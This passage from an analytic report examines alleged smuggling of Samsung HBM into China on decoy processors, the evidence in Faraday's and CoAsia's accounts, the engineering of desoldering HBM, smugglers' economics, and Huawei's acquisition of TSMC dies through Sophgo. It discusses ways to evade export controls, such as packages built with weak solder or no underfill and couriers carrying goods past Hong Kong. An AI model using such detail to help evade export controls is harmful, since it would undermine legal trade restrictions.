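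Higher prices let a smuggler tolerate more damage to the stacks. Suppose a stack costs $500 outside China. If it sells for $600 inside, five out of every six must survive the workshop to cover the cost of the memory. If it sells for $4,000, one in eight is enough. Processors, packaging and couriers add to the cost, but a method that ruins many stacks could lose money in 2025 and make a good profit a year later.

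## Did Samsung memory reach China attached to decoy processors in 2025?

SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the stockpile figures, believes that Samsung memory reached China attached to decoy processors in 2025. The accounts of one company it named fit the claim, but nobody has published a shipping record, a customer's name or an examination of one of the packages. Faraday Technology, the Taiwanese firm at the centre of the allegation, says it broke no export rules. No government appears to have charged, fined or publicly investigated anyone.

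### The route from Samsung to China

Patel and colleagues made the allegation on 16 April 2025, in a few sentences of a long article about Huawei's newest AI computer.

In their account, the memory's route starts with CoAsia Electronics, which they call Samsung's only distributor of HBM in Greater China. A distributor buys parts in bulk and resells them, often to companies too small to deal with the manufacturer directly. Greater China includes Taiwan, so a Taiwanese firm would normally order Samsung HBM from CoAsia, and the sale would not look suspicious.

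CoAsia shipped HBM2E to Faraday Technology in Hsinchu, Taiwan. The company's *Faraday Reports Third Quarter 2025 Results* (2025) describes it as a provider of chip design services and ready-made circuit designs. Faraday owns no chip factory. Such a firm designs a chip for a customer, orders the dies from a contract manufacturer, and can also arrange the packaging and buy any HBM the chip needs.

Faraday then had SPIL, a packaging company, attach the memory to a cheap processor die made on a 16-nanometre process. SPIL belongs to ASE, a much larger Taiwanese packaging group that spent $5.3 billion on factories and equipment in 2025, according to TrendForce. An order for simple packages would be minor for a group that size, and SPIL would not have needed to know what the buyers planned to do with the packages.

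Finally, Faraday shipped the packages to China, where a buyer could melt the solder and remove the memory. SemiAnalysis called these shipments "technically allowed". It said that Chinese companies could recover the memory but did not name one that had. In *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, an interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that Huawei "continues to receive HBM through this Faraday-CoAsia loophole". He repeated the April allegation but added no evidence that Huawei was the buyer.

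Most of this is ordinary business in the chip industry. Removing the memory in China would make the processor a decoy, and SemiAnalysis offered the least support for the claim that this happened.

The choice of a 16-nanometre die is also a little odd, because from early 2025 it fell under BIS's presumption that modern processor dies are controlled AI chips. A die made on an older process would have avoided that presumption. Faraday may have had a design ready before the rule came out, or the die may have needed a 16-nanometre process to exchange data with the memory, which would suggest a working chip.

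SemiAnalysis changed its description of the die. It called the die "cheap" in April, but in September Patel and colleagues wrote that CoAsia and Faraday had supplied "non-functional chips with HBM". A processor that doesn't work would be much stronger evidence of a decoy than one that is merely cheap, but they did not explain how they knew the chips didn't work.

The September article also says the December 2024 rule covered memory more advanced than HBM2E. The rule covers HBM2E as well, but this legal error does not undermine the allegation.

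### CoAsia's revenue

SemiAnalysis's main published evidence is a chart of CoAsia's revenue. The accompanying text gives no amounts, but SemiAnalysis writes that revenue had "exploded since 2025", just after the controls took effect, and that this was no coincidence.

CoAsia's territory includes mainland China, so a ban on selling HBM there should have reduced its sales. If they jumped instead, one likely reason is new customers outside the mainland, and Faraday could have been one of them.

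The chart can't show who CoAsia's customers were, though. Its revenue could also have risen because prices rose or because it sold more of other components. If CoAsia had handled the seven million stacks that Samsung reportedly sent to China in December 2024, its revenue should have jumped that month and fallen in January. SemiAnalysis dates the jump to 2025, which suggests that Samsung sold most of those stacks without CoAsia.

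The dates also suggest that SemiAnalysis had another source. Taiwan requires listed companies to publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month. SemiAnalysis says it first disclosed the scheme privately in late January 2025, before CoAsia's January figure was due. Unless the jump in revenue had already begun in December, SemiAnalysis must have suspected the scheme for some other reason and later used the revenue figures as support. A tip from someone in the supply chain would be better evidence than the chart, but SemiAnalysis has not described one.

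### Faraday's revenue and margins

Faraday's accounts are a better test because Faraday would have bought the memory and sold the packages. Its revenue rose and fell at about the time we would expect if it had. The first-quarter figure comes from Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q1 2025 earnings summary* (2025), and the latest figure comes from Faraday's own statement. The other three are approximate because they are calculated from the growth rates in those two documents.

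| Quarter | Faraday's revenue (NT$ million) | What happened in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | about 2,900 | HBM not yet controlled |
| October to December 2024 | about 2,950 | BIS announces the HBM control; exporters must comply from 31 December |
| January to March 2025 | 7,438 | SemiAnalysis discloses the alleged scheme privately |
| April to June 2025 | about 4,500 | SemiAnalysis publishes the allegation |
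| July to September 2025 | 3,236 | SemiAnalysis judges that the trade has stopped |

Revenue in the first quarter after the ban was two and a half times that of the quarter before. Two quarters later it had fallen almost back to its old level.

Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells, grew much less than revenue, rising 19% from the previous quarter to NT$1,508 million. Faraday's revenue rose by about NT$4,485 million, but only about NT$243 million of that increase, or 5%, was gross profit. In the previous quarter, gross profit was about 43% of revenue.

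Design work normally earns a high margin because the customer pays for engineers' time. A margin of 5% looks more like reselling expensive parts at close to cost. That fits SemiAnalysis's account, in which Faraday bought costly memory and resold it inside a cheap package, but it would fit a real AI chip with costly memory just as well.

The thin margin also counts slightly in Faraday's favour, because a company that knowingly ran a smuggling route with its name on the export papers would probably want more than 5% for the risk. If the packages were decoys, either someone else, perhaps the buyer in China, took most of the profit, or Faraday treated the work as an ordinary contract.

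SemiAnalysis never gave a quantity, but the revenue figures also allow a rough upper limit. In the first half of 2025, Faraday took in about NT$6 billion (roughly $185 million) more than it would have at its late-2024 level. At $140 a stack, the price implied by AI Frontiers' estimate for the December rush, that would buy about 1.3 million stacks, enough for some 165,000 Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each.

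The real number would be lower, because the extra revenue also had to cover dies, packaging and any growth in Faraday's other business. If half of it paid for memory, the total would be about 660,000 stacks. Either figure fits within the 1.6 million stacks that SemiAnalysis attributes to other suppliers and shipping methods, and even the higher one is only a tenth of the estimated stockpile.

### Innocent explanations for the same figures

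Faraday credited the first-quarter growth to mass production and advanced packaging, which has some independent support. Smartkarma's investment research page *Faraday Technology (3035 TT)* includes a note by the analyst Vincent Fernando dated 23 April 2025, a week after the allegation. Fernando attributed the growth to packaging services for AI chips and expected very strong momentum to continue into the second quarter. But SemiAnalysis describes the same type of work. Decoys and real AI chips both require packaging HBM beside a processor, so an analyst studying Faraday's sales would have trouble telling them apart.

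Before the ban, Faraday had also expected this business to grow. According to *Faraday expects contributions from AI to keep rising*, Semiconductor Packaging News' 2024 summary of a Taipei Times report, the company had raised its forecast for AI-related revenue to a high single-digit share of the year's total because of demand for packaging that puts memory beside a processor. Its president, Steve Wang, expected more growth in 2025 as more AI chips entered mass production.

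So Faraday did not invent the business line in January 2025 as a cover story, but the forecast does not explain the size of the jump. Faraday's revenue in 2024 was roughly NT$11 billion, and 9% of that is about NT$1 billion for the whole year. The extra revenue in the first quarter of 2025 alone was more than four times that amount.

The ban may explain the rest. Before December 2024, a Chinese company with its own processor design could import loose HBM and have the chip packaged in China. Once it could no longer import the memory, its obvious alternative was to have a Taiwanese firm package the chip abroad and ship it back finished. Just after the ban, that would have brought a sudden increase in low-margin orders to a company like Faraday, and extra orders for Samsung memory to CoAsia. In that case, nobody would have been planning to take the chips apart, although the arrangement could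 have had legal problems of its own if the supplier knew that the customer was a Chinese company.

This explanation accounts for the rise as well as SemiAnalysis's does, but it explains the fall less well, because a company with a real product would normally keep ordering it. The customer may have wanted only one batch, or bought early because the US government was signaling tariffs on chips. Either the customer or Faraday may also have dropped a legitimate product after the allegation appeared, to avoid trouble with US regulators.

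The fall may not have surprised Faraday either. It had projected that its revenue for the first half of 2025 would exceed its revenue for all of 2024. First-quarter revenue was so large that Faraday could meet that target even if second-quarter revenue fell by half.

Faraday's accounts make SemiAnalysis's claim more believable than the CoAsia chart alone does. They support the idea that Faraday suddenly sold many packages containing expensive parts. But they don't show whether the buyers wanted the processors, and the allegation depends on that.

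### The suspicion about weak solder

How the memory was attached could show what the companies intended. Patel and colleagues suspected that the companies had deliberately made it easy to remove, for example by using very weak solder that melts at a low temperature. They prefaced this with "We think" and reported no test of a package.

The claim about weak solder joints, if true, would be the most damaging part of the allegation. A company selling a working chip wants the memory to stay attached, so weak joints would be hard to explain except as preparation for removing it. They would also implicate SPIL, which would have had to choose the solder or accept instructions to use it. Everything else that SemiAnalysis attributes to SPIL is routine packaging work.

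A low melting point alone would prove less than a weak solder joint would, because manufacturers also use low-melting solder to protect delicate parts from heat during assembly. A laboratory could settle the matter by opening one package, measuring the solder and checking whether the processor works. SemiAnalysis has not published such an examination, and TechInsights took apart Huawei's finished accelerators, from which any decoy would already have been removed.

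### Faraday's denial

Faraday rejected the allegation in April 2025. According to TechRadar, the company denied breaching export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Wang told the Taipei Times, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering."

Faraday's denial that it broke export rules is compatible with SemiAnalysis's account, since SemiAnalysis also thought the shipments were technically legal. Faraday's denial of ties to Huawei is also compatible with the April article, which did not say that Faraday dealt with Huawei. A Chinese trader could have bought the packages and resold the memory. The denial is relevant to Patel's later claim that Huawei was receiving memory through Faraday, but that could also have happened without direct dealings between the two companies.

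If Wang is right that desoldering working memory from a finished package is "impossible", the allegation fails, because nobody would pay for a decoy. But in November 2026 The Information's sources described workshops that were removing working memory, although they ruined many of the stacks. This account suggests that "impossible" is too strong, at least for the packages those workshops handled. Faraday's packages may have been harder to take apart, or easier if SemiAnalysis was right about the solder.

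In the denial as TechRadar relays it, Faraday doesn't dispute the rest of the alleged chain, in which it bought Samsung HBM from CoAsia, SPIL packaged the memory, and the packages went to China. Those details may have been confidential between Faraday and its customers, but naming a real customer or product would have been the simplest way to answer SemiAnalysis.

CoAsia, SPIL and Samsung do not appear to have replied publicly to this allegation. Samsung's later statements to Bloomberg and The Information were about its compliance with US rules in general. Both statements could be true even if Samsung supplied the memory, because it did not normally need a US licence to sell HBM in Taiwan.

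### What happened after the allegation

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed the trade had stopped, with "revenue numbers returning to normal". They credited their own private and public disclosures, but did not say whom they had told privately in January. Faraday's accounts are broadly consistent with the fall in revenue, but less so with the claim that the disclosures caused it, since Faraday's best quarter continued for two months after the private warning. If SemiAnalysis did stop the trade, its public allegation in April probably did more than its private warning in January.

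Even a complete return to normal would show only that these companies had stopped. The memory was still valuable in China, and a buyer could have gone to another design firm whose accounts nobody was watching. SemiAnalysis warned that there could be other sources of smuggled HBM.

In February 2026, AI Frontiers reported that "several Taiwanese companies" had loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors in late 2024 and early 2025. It also cited SemiAnalysis's judgement that the breach was contained, again because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. It predicted that others would try the same thing, if they were not already doing so.

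AI Frontiers mentions no evidence beyond SemiAnalysis's, so it doesn't independently confirm the scheme. Its phrase "loosely attaching" also sounds firmer than SemiAnalysis's own suspicion about the solder. TechRadar repeated the story in November 2026, so three publications have described the scheme, all apparently relying on SemiAnalysis.

AI Frontiers also urged BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly broken the rules by supplying HBM in lightly assembled products, and to punish any that had. No investigation was probably public at the time, or it would not have asked for one. As of December 2026, neither BIS nor the Taiwanese and South Korean authorities appear to have announced an investigation or a penalty against CoAsia, Faraday, SPIL or Samsung over the packages. A confidential investigation remains possible, because regulators often investigate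 for years before announcing anything.

The US government reacted differently when chips from another Taiwanese company, TSMC, were found in a Huawei product. It opened an investigation in 2024 and then ordered TSMC to stop exporting AI chips to China (한, 2026, *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장*). A Samsung stack inside a Huawei accelerator is less useful to an investigator than the TSMC chips were, because it could have reached China before the ban.

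In June 2025, two months after the allegation, Taiwan added 601 entities to its export control list, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025). TrendForce linked the move to a US warning in May about the use of Huawei's Ascend chips and did not connect it to the memory. The listing makes it riskier for a Taiwanese firm to supply Huawei directly, but would do little to stop sales of packages to an unlisted Chinese trader.

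### How the November 2026 scheme differs

Both schemes rely on the same gap in the rule and end with someone in China removing Korean memory from a cheap processor, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Alleged in April 2025 | Reported in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Samsung HBM2E | Samsung and SK hynix HBM3E |
| Who orders the memory | Faraday, an established design company, through Samsung's distributor | A small design firm that the smuggler owns |
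| Processor | A cheap 16-nanometre die | A server processor too weak for any data centre |
| Packaging | SPIL, a Taiwanese company | Packaging houses in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia |
| Route | Faraday ships the packages to China | Exported to Hong Kong, then carried into mainland China |
| Border crossing | No concealment alleged | Hidden in luggage and car boots |
| Source of the account | A research firm, partly from company revenue | Smugglers, customers and supply-chain sources, nearly all unnamed |

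Smugglers now carry newer memory because Huawei needs it. TechInsights found HBM2E in the Ascend 910C, so the memory Faraday allegedly shipped would have suited the accelerator Huawei was making at the time. HBM3E is much faster, and the $4,000 a Shenzhen broker quoted for it is many times the price of HBM2E in late 2024. A smuggler can now make money from a few luggage-sized loads, but would have needed large shipments in 2025.

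Outsiders can detect the trade more easily when the company placing the order publishes its revenue. Faraday and CoAsia do, so an analyst could notice a sudden jump within weeks and name them. A small private firm does not, and it also has less legitimate business to lose if exposed. Smugglers may have learned from the publicity in 2025, but the coverage does not connect the man in the November report to Faraday, CoAsia or SPIL. He could have found the same gap by reading the rule.

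The two schemes also differ in how the goods enter mainland China. In SemiAnalysis's account, Faraday exported the packages. If the allegation is correct, the companies concealed the purpose of the packages but not the shipment, and Taiwan's customs records should show how many Faraday sent and to whom. In the November scheme, the declared shipment ends in Hong Kong, and couriers carry the goods to the mainland.

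The smugglers probably hide the packages on that last stretch to avoid Chinese import taxes and customs records. Hiding them there doesn't help the smugglers under US law, which already treats Hong Kong as part of China. It does make the workshop harder to trace, because an investigator with every export declaration could follow the memory to Hong Kong but would need an informant or a seizure to find where it went next.

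## Can memory and processors be taken off finished products and used again?

Faraday's president, Steve Wang, said it was impossible to recover HBM by desoldering it. Engineering papers suggest that this is nearly true of ordinary AI accelerators, in which hardened resin holds the memory in place, but that it isn't true of every possible package. Parts on an ordinary circuit board are much easier to remove than HBM.

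### How a stack is attached

An ordinary circuit board has no room for the thousand or more wires that connect an HBM stack to its processor, as SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains. The packaging house therefore places the stack and the processor side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. The interposer sits on a larger base, which sits on the circuit board.

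Solder joins each layer to the next, and the joints get smaller towards the top. *HexaMesh* (2022), a paper on chip design, gives the typical spacing between joints as 500 to 1,000 micrometres where the package meets the circuit board, 150 to 200 where the interposer meets the base, and 30 to 60 where the chips meet the interposer. A human hair is about 70 micrometres wide. A single stack has thousands of the smallest joints, including those for power and testing, and nearly all of them must be in good condition for the stack to be used again.

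The packaging house normally fills the gap under the stack with liquid resin, which hardens around the joints. This "underfill" spreads the strain as the package heats and cools, so the joints last for years, but it also glues the stack down. Goh, Ng and Mui (2003), engineers at AMD, wrote that manufacturers cannot rework a package once ordinary underfill has cured, and often throw faulty ones away.

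The stack itself is fragile. *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack*, a 2023 SK hynix paper by Lee, Park and colleagues, describes building a stack 0.72 millimetres high from eight memory dies and a base die, with gaps of 15 micrometres between the dies. The test stacks in *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021), which imitate HBM, used dies only 50 micrometres thick. Newer products have more layers, such as the Micron HBM3E stack in TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, which has twelve memory dies.

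### What heat and force do to a stack

A workshop has to melt the solder under a memory stack to remove it, but solder also joins the dies inside the stack. If both kinds melt at similar temperatures, the heat that frees the stack can also loosen the joints between the dies, leaving only the surrounding resin to hold them in place.

The materials also expand at different rates. Silicon grows by about 3 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius, while the resin that Lee and colleagues used inside their stack grows by 18 millionths. Over a rise of 200 degrees, 10 millimetres of silicon lengthens by 6 micrometres, and the same length of resin would lengthen by 36 if nothing held it back. Because the two stick together, they bend and strain each other. The three moulding resins that the SK hynix engineers compared expanded about three times as fast above their softening points, which lay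 between 152 and 186°C, as below them. *Module Stress Reduction for 2.5D TSV Based Heterogeneous Package* gives a peak soldering temperature of 240 to 260°C, which is above all three softening points.

A slight bend can ruin the stack. When Lee and colleagues assembled a stack, some joints failed to form if the memory dies warped by more than about 20 micrometres, though a different assembly order raised the limit to 30. A recovered stack that has warped may not sit flat enough for the next packaging house to solder it.

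Force is also a risk because the dies crack easily. SK hynix melts the solder in its stacks without pressing on the dies. Samsung and Micron press their dies together with heat and a layer of film, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Leads The Way To Defect-Free Bumps*. Lee and colleagues noted that the risk of cracking limits how much pressure a manufacturer can use. A workshop prying a stack out of hardened resin has less control than a factory.

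But heat alone does not necessarily destroy HBM. The SK hynix engineers mounted their stack on an interposer and a base, much as in a real accelerator, and put it through six cycles of soldering heat. The stack passed this test and later ones, which included about a thousand hours at 150°C. The engineers did not remove the stack, so the experiment does not show that recovery works. But it rules out the simplest argument for Wang's position, that a finished stack cannot survive being heated until solder melts.

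### What repair engineers can and cannot do

The literature on electronics repair mostly supports Wang. SMT007 Magazine (2026), a trade publication for circuit-board manufacturers, warned that heat makes removing underfilled parts less predictable. It preferred grinding the part away, which saves the board but destroys the part. Some makers sell underfill designed for later removal, but I-Connect007's *Filling the Gap* called the work "very cumbersome" even with this underfill, and reported low yields.

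These engineers want to save an expensive board and don't mind losing the faulty part. A smuggler's workshop has more freedom because it can destroy everything except the part it wants, but that part is the most delicate one in the package.

Physicists have removed chips from similar tiny joints that had no resin around them. *Development of an Indium Bump Bond Process for Silicon Pixel Detectors* describes replacing faulty chips on unfinished particle-detector modules. The replacements had fewer good joints than the originals, and the group could not repair a module after gluing it to its base plate. The comparison with HBM is loose because the joints were made of indium, a soft metal, and the group threw away the chips it removed.

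TechInsights also extracted its Micron stack from a finished Nvidia B300 accelerator. This shows that a well-equipped laboratory can remove the memory in good enough condition to study, but not that the memory still works afterward. TechInsights didn't need it to work, because it then examined the stack layer by layer.

Manufacturers' behaviour suggests that removal is at least uneconomic for them. According to *NVIDIA Reportedly Updates Policy, Requires Full Testing of HBM Stacks* (TrendForce, 2025), Nvidia began to require memory makers to test every stack before packaging because a single faulty stack could ruin a whole package. ServeTheHome reported that SK hynix described such a test at the 2026 Hot Chips conference. In *TSMC’s HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say* (Patterson, 2026), the analyst Neil Shah still counted high scrap costs among the drawbacks of TSMC's packaging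 method. Factories would have less to scrap if they could replace bad stacks cheaply. Smugglers may still find removal worthwhile, because they don't have to guarantee, as a factory does, that a repaired accelerator will run for years.

### A package built to come apart

Someone who planned from the start to remove the memory could avoid several of these problems. The processor in a decoy doesn't have to survive, and the joints only have to last through the trip to Shenzhen, so the packaging house could leave out the underfill. It could also attach the stack with solder that melts at a lower temperature than the solder inside the stack.

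If SemiAnalysis was right about weak solder in the 2025 packages, Wang's claim about desoldering would have been wrong for his own company's packages, even if it was reasonable for normal products.

The position of the solder matters as much as its melting point. *Occamy* (2025), a paper on a research processor with two HBM2E stacks, describes low-temperature, bismuth-based solder between the interposer and the circuit board. Solder there would help someone remove the whole assembly but not the memory alone. An investigator with one of the 2025 packages should therefore examine the joints directly under the memory and check for underfill around them.

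Leaving out the underfill would also make it harder for a packaging house to plead ignorance. Its engineers would know the package was unlikely to last in a server and would probably ask why the customer wanted it. A smuggler who wants to hide the plan from the packaging house has to accept normal assembly, with underfill, and lose more memory.

The November 2026 accounts are slightly more consistent with normally assembled packages than with packages designed to be taken apart. TechRadar relayed a Seoul Economic Daily report that failure rates are high, and we would expect fewer losses if the smugglers were using packages designed for disassembly. But unskilled work could also explain the damage, and no account gives a failure rate.

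The accounts also don't show how many of the recovered stacks work in an accelerator, and nobody has published a test of one. But people pay for the memory, which is reasonable evidence that some of it works, since customers would soon stop buying if none did. Wang's claim of "impossible" is therefore very likely wrong for these packages.

### How much memory can a smuggler afford to ruin?

Packaging and transport costs reduce the share of stacks that a smuggler can afford to ruin. The following example takes them into account, using the Shenzhen broker's price of $4,000 a stack. Every other figure is an assumption:

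- Each decoy package holds four stacks.
- The processor die and packaging cost $600 per package.
- Transport, couriers and the workshop cost another $200.
- The smuggler pays for every stack but can sell only those that survive.

The smuggler's purchase price for HBM3E is unknown, so the table uses both $500 and $1,500. The last column uses a selling price of $600 to represent the market a year earlier.

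| Share of stacks ruined | Bought at $500, sold at $4,000 | Bought at $1,500, sold at $4,000 | Bought at $500, sold at $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10,000 profit | $6,000 profit | $880 loss |
| 50% | $5,200 profit | $1,200 profit | $1,600 loss |
| 80% | $400 profit | $3,600 loss | $2,320 loss |

If stacks cost $500 each to buy, the smuggler breaks even when about 82% of them fail. At $1,500 each, the break-even failure rate falls to about 57%, so the worldwide memory shortage could hurt this business as well as help it. At the old selling price, the smuggler would lose money even if every $500 stack survived, because four stacks would sell for $2,400 and cost $2,800 to buy, package and deliver.

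Prices were much lower at the time of the 2025 allegation, so removing the memory would have made sense only if packaging was very cheap and few stacks broke. If the allegation is true, this gives some support to the suspicion that the packages came apart easily. But it could equally be a reason to doubt that anyone was removing the memory.

The buyer also takes a risk, because a stack can look intact and still have a fault that appears only after a packaging house has bonded it to a new processor. Suppose that 95% of recovered stacks are good, and that one bad stack ruins an accelerator. If each accelerator needs eight stacks, only about 66% of the accelerators will work (0.95⁸). The buyer would then spend about $48,000 on memory for each working accelerator, instead of $32,000.

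Testing the stacks first would reduce that loss. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Are You Ready For HBM4?*, the base die typically contains a simple test engine and ports that give direct access to the memory. Using these features on a loose stack requires equipment that can make contact with its tiny joints, and a small workshop may not have that equipment. A seller who can't show that a stack works would probably get less than the full $4,000 for it.

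### Could workshops strip accelerators that were sold legally?

Nvidia's H20, which Chinese companies could buy without a licence until April 2025, is the obvious product to strip for its memory. It is speculation that anyone does this, and judging by prices, it looks like a poor business.

In July 2025, a server with eight H20s was likely to cost more than 1 million yuan ($139,400), according to industry sources in BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report. That is about $17,400 per accelerator, including its share of the server. If an H20 has six stacks and each had sold for $700, a buyer who destroyed a useful accelerator for its memory would have recovered $4,200, about a quarter of its price, even with no losses.

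Removing the memory comes closer to breaking even at 2026 prices. Six stacks at $4,000 each would be worth $24,000, so an owner who had paid $17,400 for an H20 could break even if 73% of the stacks survived. But this assumes the H20's memory sells for as much as new HBM3E, and that the H20 itself has not become more valuable during the shortage. That survival rate would also be hard to reach with a properly underfilled accelerator. Broken H20s are a more plausible source, because their owners have less to lose and a fault in the processor need not affect the memory.

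### Shops that repair banned accelerators

Chinese technicians have plenty of experience with Nvidia hardware. Two repair firms in Shenzhen told Reuters anonymously that around a dozen small companies were repairing advanced Nvidia accelerators by July 2025. Most of their work was on the H100, with some on the older A100. The United States had banned sales of both to China in September 2022, before the H100 launched.

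One of the two firms had spent 15 years fixing gaming processors before it began repairing AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a separate company, which was repairing up to 500 accelerators a month and advertised a test room with space for 256 servers. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per repair. The second firm had switched from renting out accelerators to repairing them. It could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of the original selling price.

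Together the two could handle 700 accelerators a month, or 8,400 a year. This suggests that thousands of banned accelerators were in use in China, and that some had been used heavily enough to wear out. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia accelerator generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. The totals can't be read as a count of smuggled chips, because they are based on the firms' own figures for their best months or full capacity, and the same accelerator can come back more than once.

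Repairing these accelerators is legal in China. Nvidia cannot legally supply replacements or support for restricted products there, and a spokesperson told Reuters that using them without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Repair firms' orders suggest that many owners still consider it workable.

The shops' services included finding and fixing memory faults and replacing broken parts. Reuters did not report that they replaced individual HBM stacks, and most repairs were probably easier jobs, such as fixing fans, power components or the circuit board. The shops had no legal supply from Nvidia, so some of their spare parts presumably came from accelerators that were beyond repair. The repair trade shows that Shenzhen has people with relevant skills and equipment, but not that they can recover HBM.

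### Gaming cards rebuilt for AI

The memory on a gaming card is easier to reuse. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 and 5090 use graphics memory in separate packages on the circuit board, not HBM on an interposer. The joints are roughly ten to thirty times as far apart as HBM's, and board repairers handle these parts routinely. A workshop can also move the processor to another board in its original package, without touching the delicate joints inside.

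A gaming card has a bulky cooler that fits badly in a crowded server, and it may have too little memory for a large AI model. Rebuilding the card can fix both problems. Chinese sellers have offered RTX 4090s rebuilt with 48 gigabytes of memory, double the original amount. In November 2026, HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína trükkös módszerrel kerüli meg a HBM-tilalmat* (2026), an article on a Hungarian hardware news site, reported that the memory shortage had led people to dismantle RTX 5090s too and build their processors and memory into AI accelerators. The article gave no volumes, prices or named workshops, so it is weak evidence for the size of the trade.

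The price of the cards is also uncertain. A TechRadar headline gave a price of up to $9,000 for an RTX 5090, which had launched at $1,999, and reported that AI server builders were buying them by the pallet. But according to the same headline, the photos behind the story might be AI-generated. The headline did not mention China.

The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are both powerful enough to fall under the US controls, even though Nvidia sells them to gamers. Chips not meant for data centres are exempt only below a TPP of 4,800. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the 4090's TPP is about 5,300 and the 5090's is about 6,700. The 4090 came under the controls with the October 2023 rule, a little over a year after its launch. According to HardverFokusz.hu, the standard 5090 is banned from export to China, where Nvidia offers a modified version, the RTX 5090D V2.

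A standard 5090 that a workshop rebuilds therefore already needed a licence to enter China, whereas a decoy package may need one only after the workshop has taken it apart. Rebuilding makes the 5090 more useful, but someone still has to smuggle it into China first, as with the H100s in the repair shops.

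## How did Huawei get processor dies made by TSMC?

Huawei appears to have obtained the dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip design firm that ordered them from TSMC as if they were its own product. As in the decoy schemes, a design firm could buy something that the final user could not. The evidence is stronger than in those schemes because processor dies are easier to trace than memory stacks. Samsung's memory stacks look much alike, but TSMC makes each processor die to a particular customer's design, and the die inside a Huawei accelerator matched the design Sophgo had ordered.

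### From the 2020 ban to the teardown

TSMC made chips for Huawei until the United States tightened its restrictions in 2020, then stopped taking new orders from the company, according to Lim (2024) in *TSMC says it will take ‘prompt action to ensure compliance’*.

Huawei could still design accelerators, but it needed a factory to make them. The obvious Chinese choice was SMIC, but according to Patel and colleagues, it struggled to get production going and made many faulty dies. Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, so TSMC could make chips for it as long as they stayed below the performance limits that have applied to all Chinese customers since October 2022.

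Sophgo also had a plausible reason to order advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* describes it as an ally of Bitmain, which supplies cryptocurrency-mining machines. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote that Huawei used Sophgo as a front company in 2023 and 2024. The public accounts do not explain how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei or who arranged it.

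The scheme came to light in October 2024. On 17 October, The Information reported that the US Commerce Department had asked TSMC whether it was making phone or AI chips for Huawei. That month TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die. TSMC reported the finding to the Commerce Department, according to the Taipei Times, which misdates the report to October 2023.

TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips that could be used for AI and were made on a 7-nanometre or finer process. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the Entity List.

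### How many dies Huawei received

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei used Sophgo to buy about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into dies. They estimate that these wafers yielded 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so this mix would use all the dies. If Huawei had made only 910Cs, it could have made at most 1.45 million.

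Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, gave a similar figure, telling Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and "likely ended up with Huawei". His estimate appeared eight days before SemiAnalysis's article, so he did not take it from there, though both may have relied on the same information. Moolenaar's letter cites SemiAnalysis for both the number of dies and their value, so it is not a separate estimate.

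SemiAnalysis called this stock a "die bank" and expected it to run out by about June 2026. SemiAnalysis's production figures make that plausible. If all of Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 were 910Bs, except for the 653,000 910Cs in 2025, they would contain about 1.97 million dies. If 30% of packages had failed and Huawei had lost their dies, it would have used about 2.8 million. Some of the dies came from SMIC, so the TSMC stock could have lasted longer. Huawei was also running short of the memory that accelerators need.

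The teardowns support the claim that TSMC was Huawei's main supplier, though they can't confirm the total. SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs, and that all of them contained TSMC dies. It did not say how many chips they had examined.

The average price would be about $172 per die, or $345 for the two in a 910C. At the start of 2026, a 910C card sold for about 90,000 yuan, or roughly $13,400. The dies were a small part of the card's price, so Huawei could have paid an intermediary generously for them.

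### What TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei replied

TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, was committed to complying with the law and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. In October 2024, Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Reuters could not reach Sophgo for comment in April 2025.

Huawei did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment in October 2024. The Taipei Times reported that month that Huawei had said all its advanced chips came from SMIC. The teardowns contradict that claim, at least for the Ascend processors.

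Sophgo's denial is hard to reconcile with a matching die, unless another company bought the dies from Sophgo or used its name. TSMC's statement could be true if it means only that TSMC sold nothing to Huawei knowingly or directly. But TSMC may have broken the rules even if it didn't know Huawei was involved. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made this die for any company headquartered in China, because it was designed for AI.

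In TSMC's defence, a manufacturer may find it hard to tell how powerful a customer's chip will be. The Commerce Department's BIS accepted this in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the rule it wrote after the case. It noted that a contract may forbid the manufacturer to analyse the customer's design file, and that even the file may not reveal the chip's performance. This defence is stronger if Sophgo disguised the design well than if the die was obviously an AI processor.

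### The fine that nobody has announced

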